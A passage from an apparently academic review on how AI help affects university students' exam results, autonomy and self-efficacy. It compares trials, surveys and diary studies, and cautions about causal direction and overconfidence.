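| Assigned review with AI hints | Exam | +0.67* | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| | Self-regulation | −0.31 | −0.17 | −0.48* |
| Assigned review with workbook answers only | Exam | +0.74 | −0.54* | −0.04 |
| | Self-regulation | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.97* |
| AI help on request, chosen by the student | Exam | −0.20 | −0.03 | +0.38* |
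| | Autonomy | −0.38* | −0.20 | −0.12 |

(The thirds are by earlier physics marks. Self-regulation is the part of autonomy measured in the first trial. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.)

Compulsory review seems to have helped the weakest students in the exam and made the strongest less self-directed. But the strongest students had similar results, or worse ones for self-regulation, when they got only workbook answers. Their decline may therefore have come from having a system decide what they should revise, with or without AI. The weakest students also gained about as much without the AI hints, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Their gains may have come mostly from going over old mistakes.

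The pattern reversed when help was voluntary. The strongest students improved their exam scores, while the weakest became less autonomous. This fits the older finding that struggling learners make poorer use of help they have to ask for. When the algorithm chose the kind of help, neither exam scores nor autonomy clearly changed.

Dai and colleagues are too confident in concluding that voluntary help did not reduce the strongest students' autonomy. These students' scores on the questions closest to self-regulation fell by 0.33 SD, with a 95% range of about −0.69 to +0.04, so a moderate loss is quite possible.

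The differences between strong and weak students are also uncertain. In the first trial, each third of each group had only 10 to 17 students. Across both trials, Dai and colleagues estimated 36 effects on separate thirds of the students. About two would be significant by chance alone, but seven were, so at least one of the seven is probably real, though it is hard to say which.

### Whether low confidence or AI dependence comes first

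Zhang surveyed 428 students at five Chinese universities and found that those with lower academic self-efficacy depended more on AI, with a correlation of −0.42. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* (Alqahtani, 2026) surveyed 227 students in Riyadh and found the opposite. Students who were one SD more dependent on AI had academic self-efficacy 0.25 SD higher, after accounting for daily AI use, age, subject and other factors.

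The wording of the survey questions may explain part of the contradiction. Zhang's item mentions the student's own efforts, while Alqahtani used general questions about managing academic challenges. A student who gets through every assignment with ChatGPT could truthfully say that she manages those challenges. Alqahtani also suggests that success with AI may reinforce students' belief in their own ability. The two surveys also differed in country, in how they measured dependence and in what they adjusted for, and these differences could also contribute to the contradiction.

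Zhang measured self-efficacy three weeks before dependence, but measured each only once, so this order doesn't establish that low confidence comes first. A student who had relied on a chatbot for the previous year might already have lost confidence by the first questionnaire.

Chen and colleagues came closer to establishing which comes first, low confidence or heavy AI use, in a university course on mathematical proof. They asked 153 students about their self-efficacy before giving them access to the course's chatbot. Among students with the same mark on the second midterm exam, those who had rated themselves one point higher on a seven-point scale later sent the chatbot 39% fewer messages. Low confidence therefore came before heavy use of this chatbot. However, students were free to use other AI tools for homework throughout the course, and those could have affected their confidence before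 they were asked about it.

The students who sent more messages also did worse on the third midterm, which they took without AI. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the link between low confidence and low marks ran through the chatbot:

1. A student one point less confident sent about 21 more messages.
2. Each extra message went with a mark 0.03 points lower.
3. The link through the chatbot was therefore about 21 × 0.03 ≈ 0.6 points.

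When all the estimated links are added up, a student who was one point less confident scored about 6.6 points lower, so the chatbot accounts for roughly a tenth of the difference. Even that may overstate its effect, because students who were falling behind had more reason to ask for help. The trial's random assignment provides better evidence about the effect of access. Students who got the AI tools early scored 2.6 points higher on homework but no better on the next exam.

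In *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* (Li, Yang and Bao, 2026), 260 Chinese design students reported how much they used AI and how confident they felt about their design work over 14 days of classes. After a day when students used AI more than they usually did, they tended to be more confident the next day. After a day when they were more confident than usual, they tended to use AI more. Both effects were tiny, at 0.04 and 0.06 SD respectively.

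These results don't contradict Zhang's. A student with many daily hassles might use AI constantly and average 40 out of 100 in confidence, while a classmate who rarely uses it averages 70. Both could be a point more confident after a day of heavier use. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that students with more daily hassles used AI more and were less confident on average, but their confidence rose more after a day of heavy use.

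Neither AI use nor confidence clearly comes first, and each may affect the other. The diary also covers only a few weeks, and a project that is going well could raise both. To test whether confidence affects AI use, researchers could randomly give some students a series of problems they can solve alone, then see whether those students use a chatbot less. To test whether AI use affects confidence, they could give a random half of students AI for a term and track their confidence with and without it. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* is close to the second experiment, and it found no average change in self-efficacy.

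### When more confidence is a mistake

Confidence and performance did not always improve together in the studies that measured both. The Middlebury students learned more with AI without feeling more effective. The programming students became more confident about prompting without performing better.

Greater confidence can help a student who underrates herself, even if her ability hasn't improved. Suppose she expects to score 40 on an exam but would actually score 55. If a few encouraging sessions with a chatbot raise her expectation to 55, her view of her ability becomes more accurate. She may also be more willing to try hard exercises, which could help her improve. But if her expectation kept rising past 55 while her ability stayed the same, she would be overconfident.

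Whether she is mistaken also depends on which of the three beliefs has grown. One of Chen and colleagues' students made this distinction without a questionnaire prompting it. The AI reassured the student that a finished solution was correct, but as for "feeling more confident with new problems, not entirely".

Another student, in Schotter and colleagues' course, had enjoyed coding since middle school but thought she would fail every job interview. After using ChatGPT she began to see programming as a possible career, because she had "something to lean on when I can't figure it out". That confidence is reasonable if her future employer lets her use a chatbot, but it would help her less in job interviews if she had to write the code alone.
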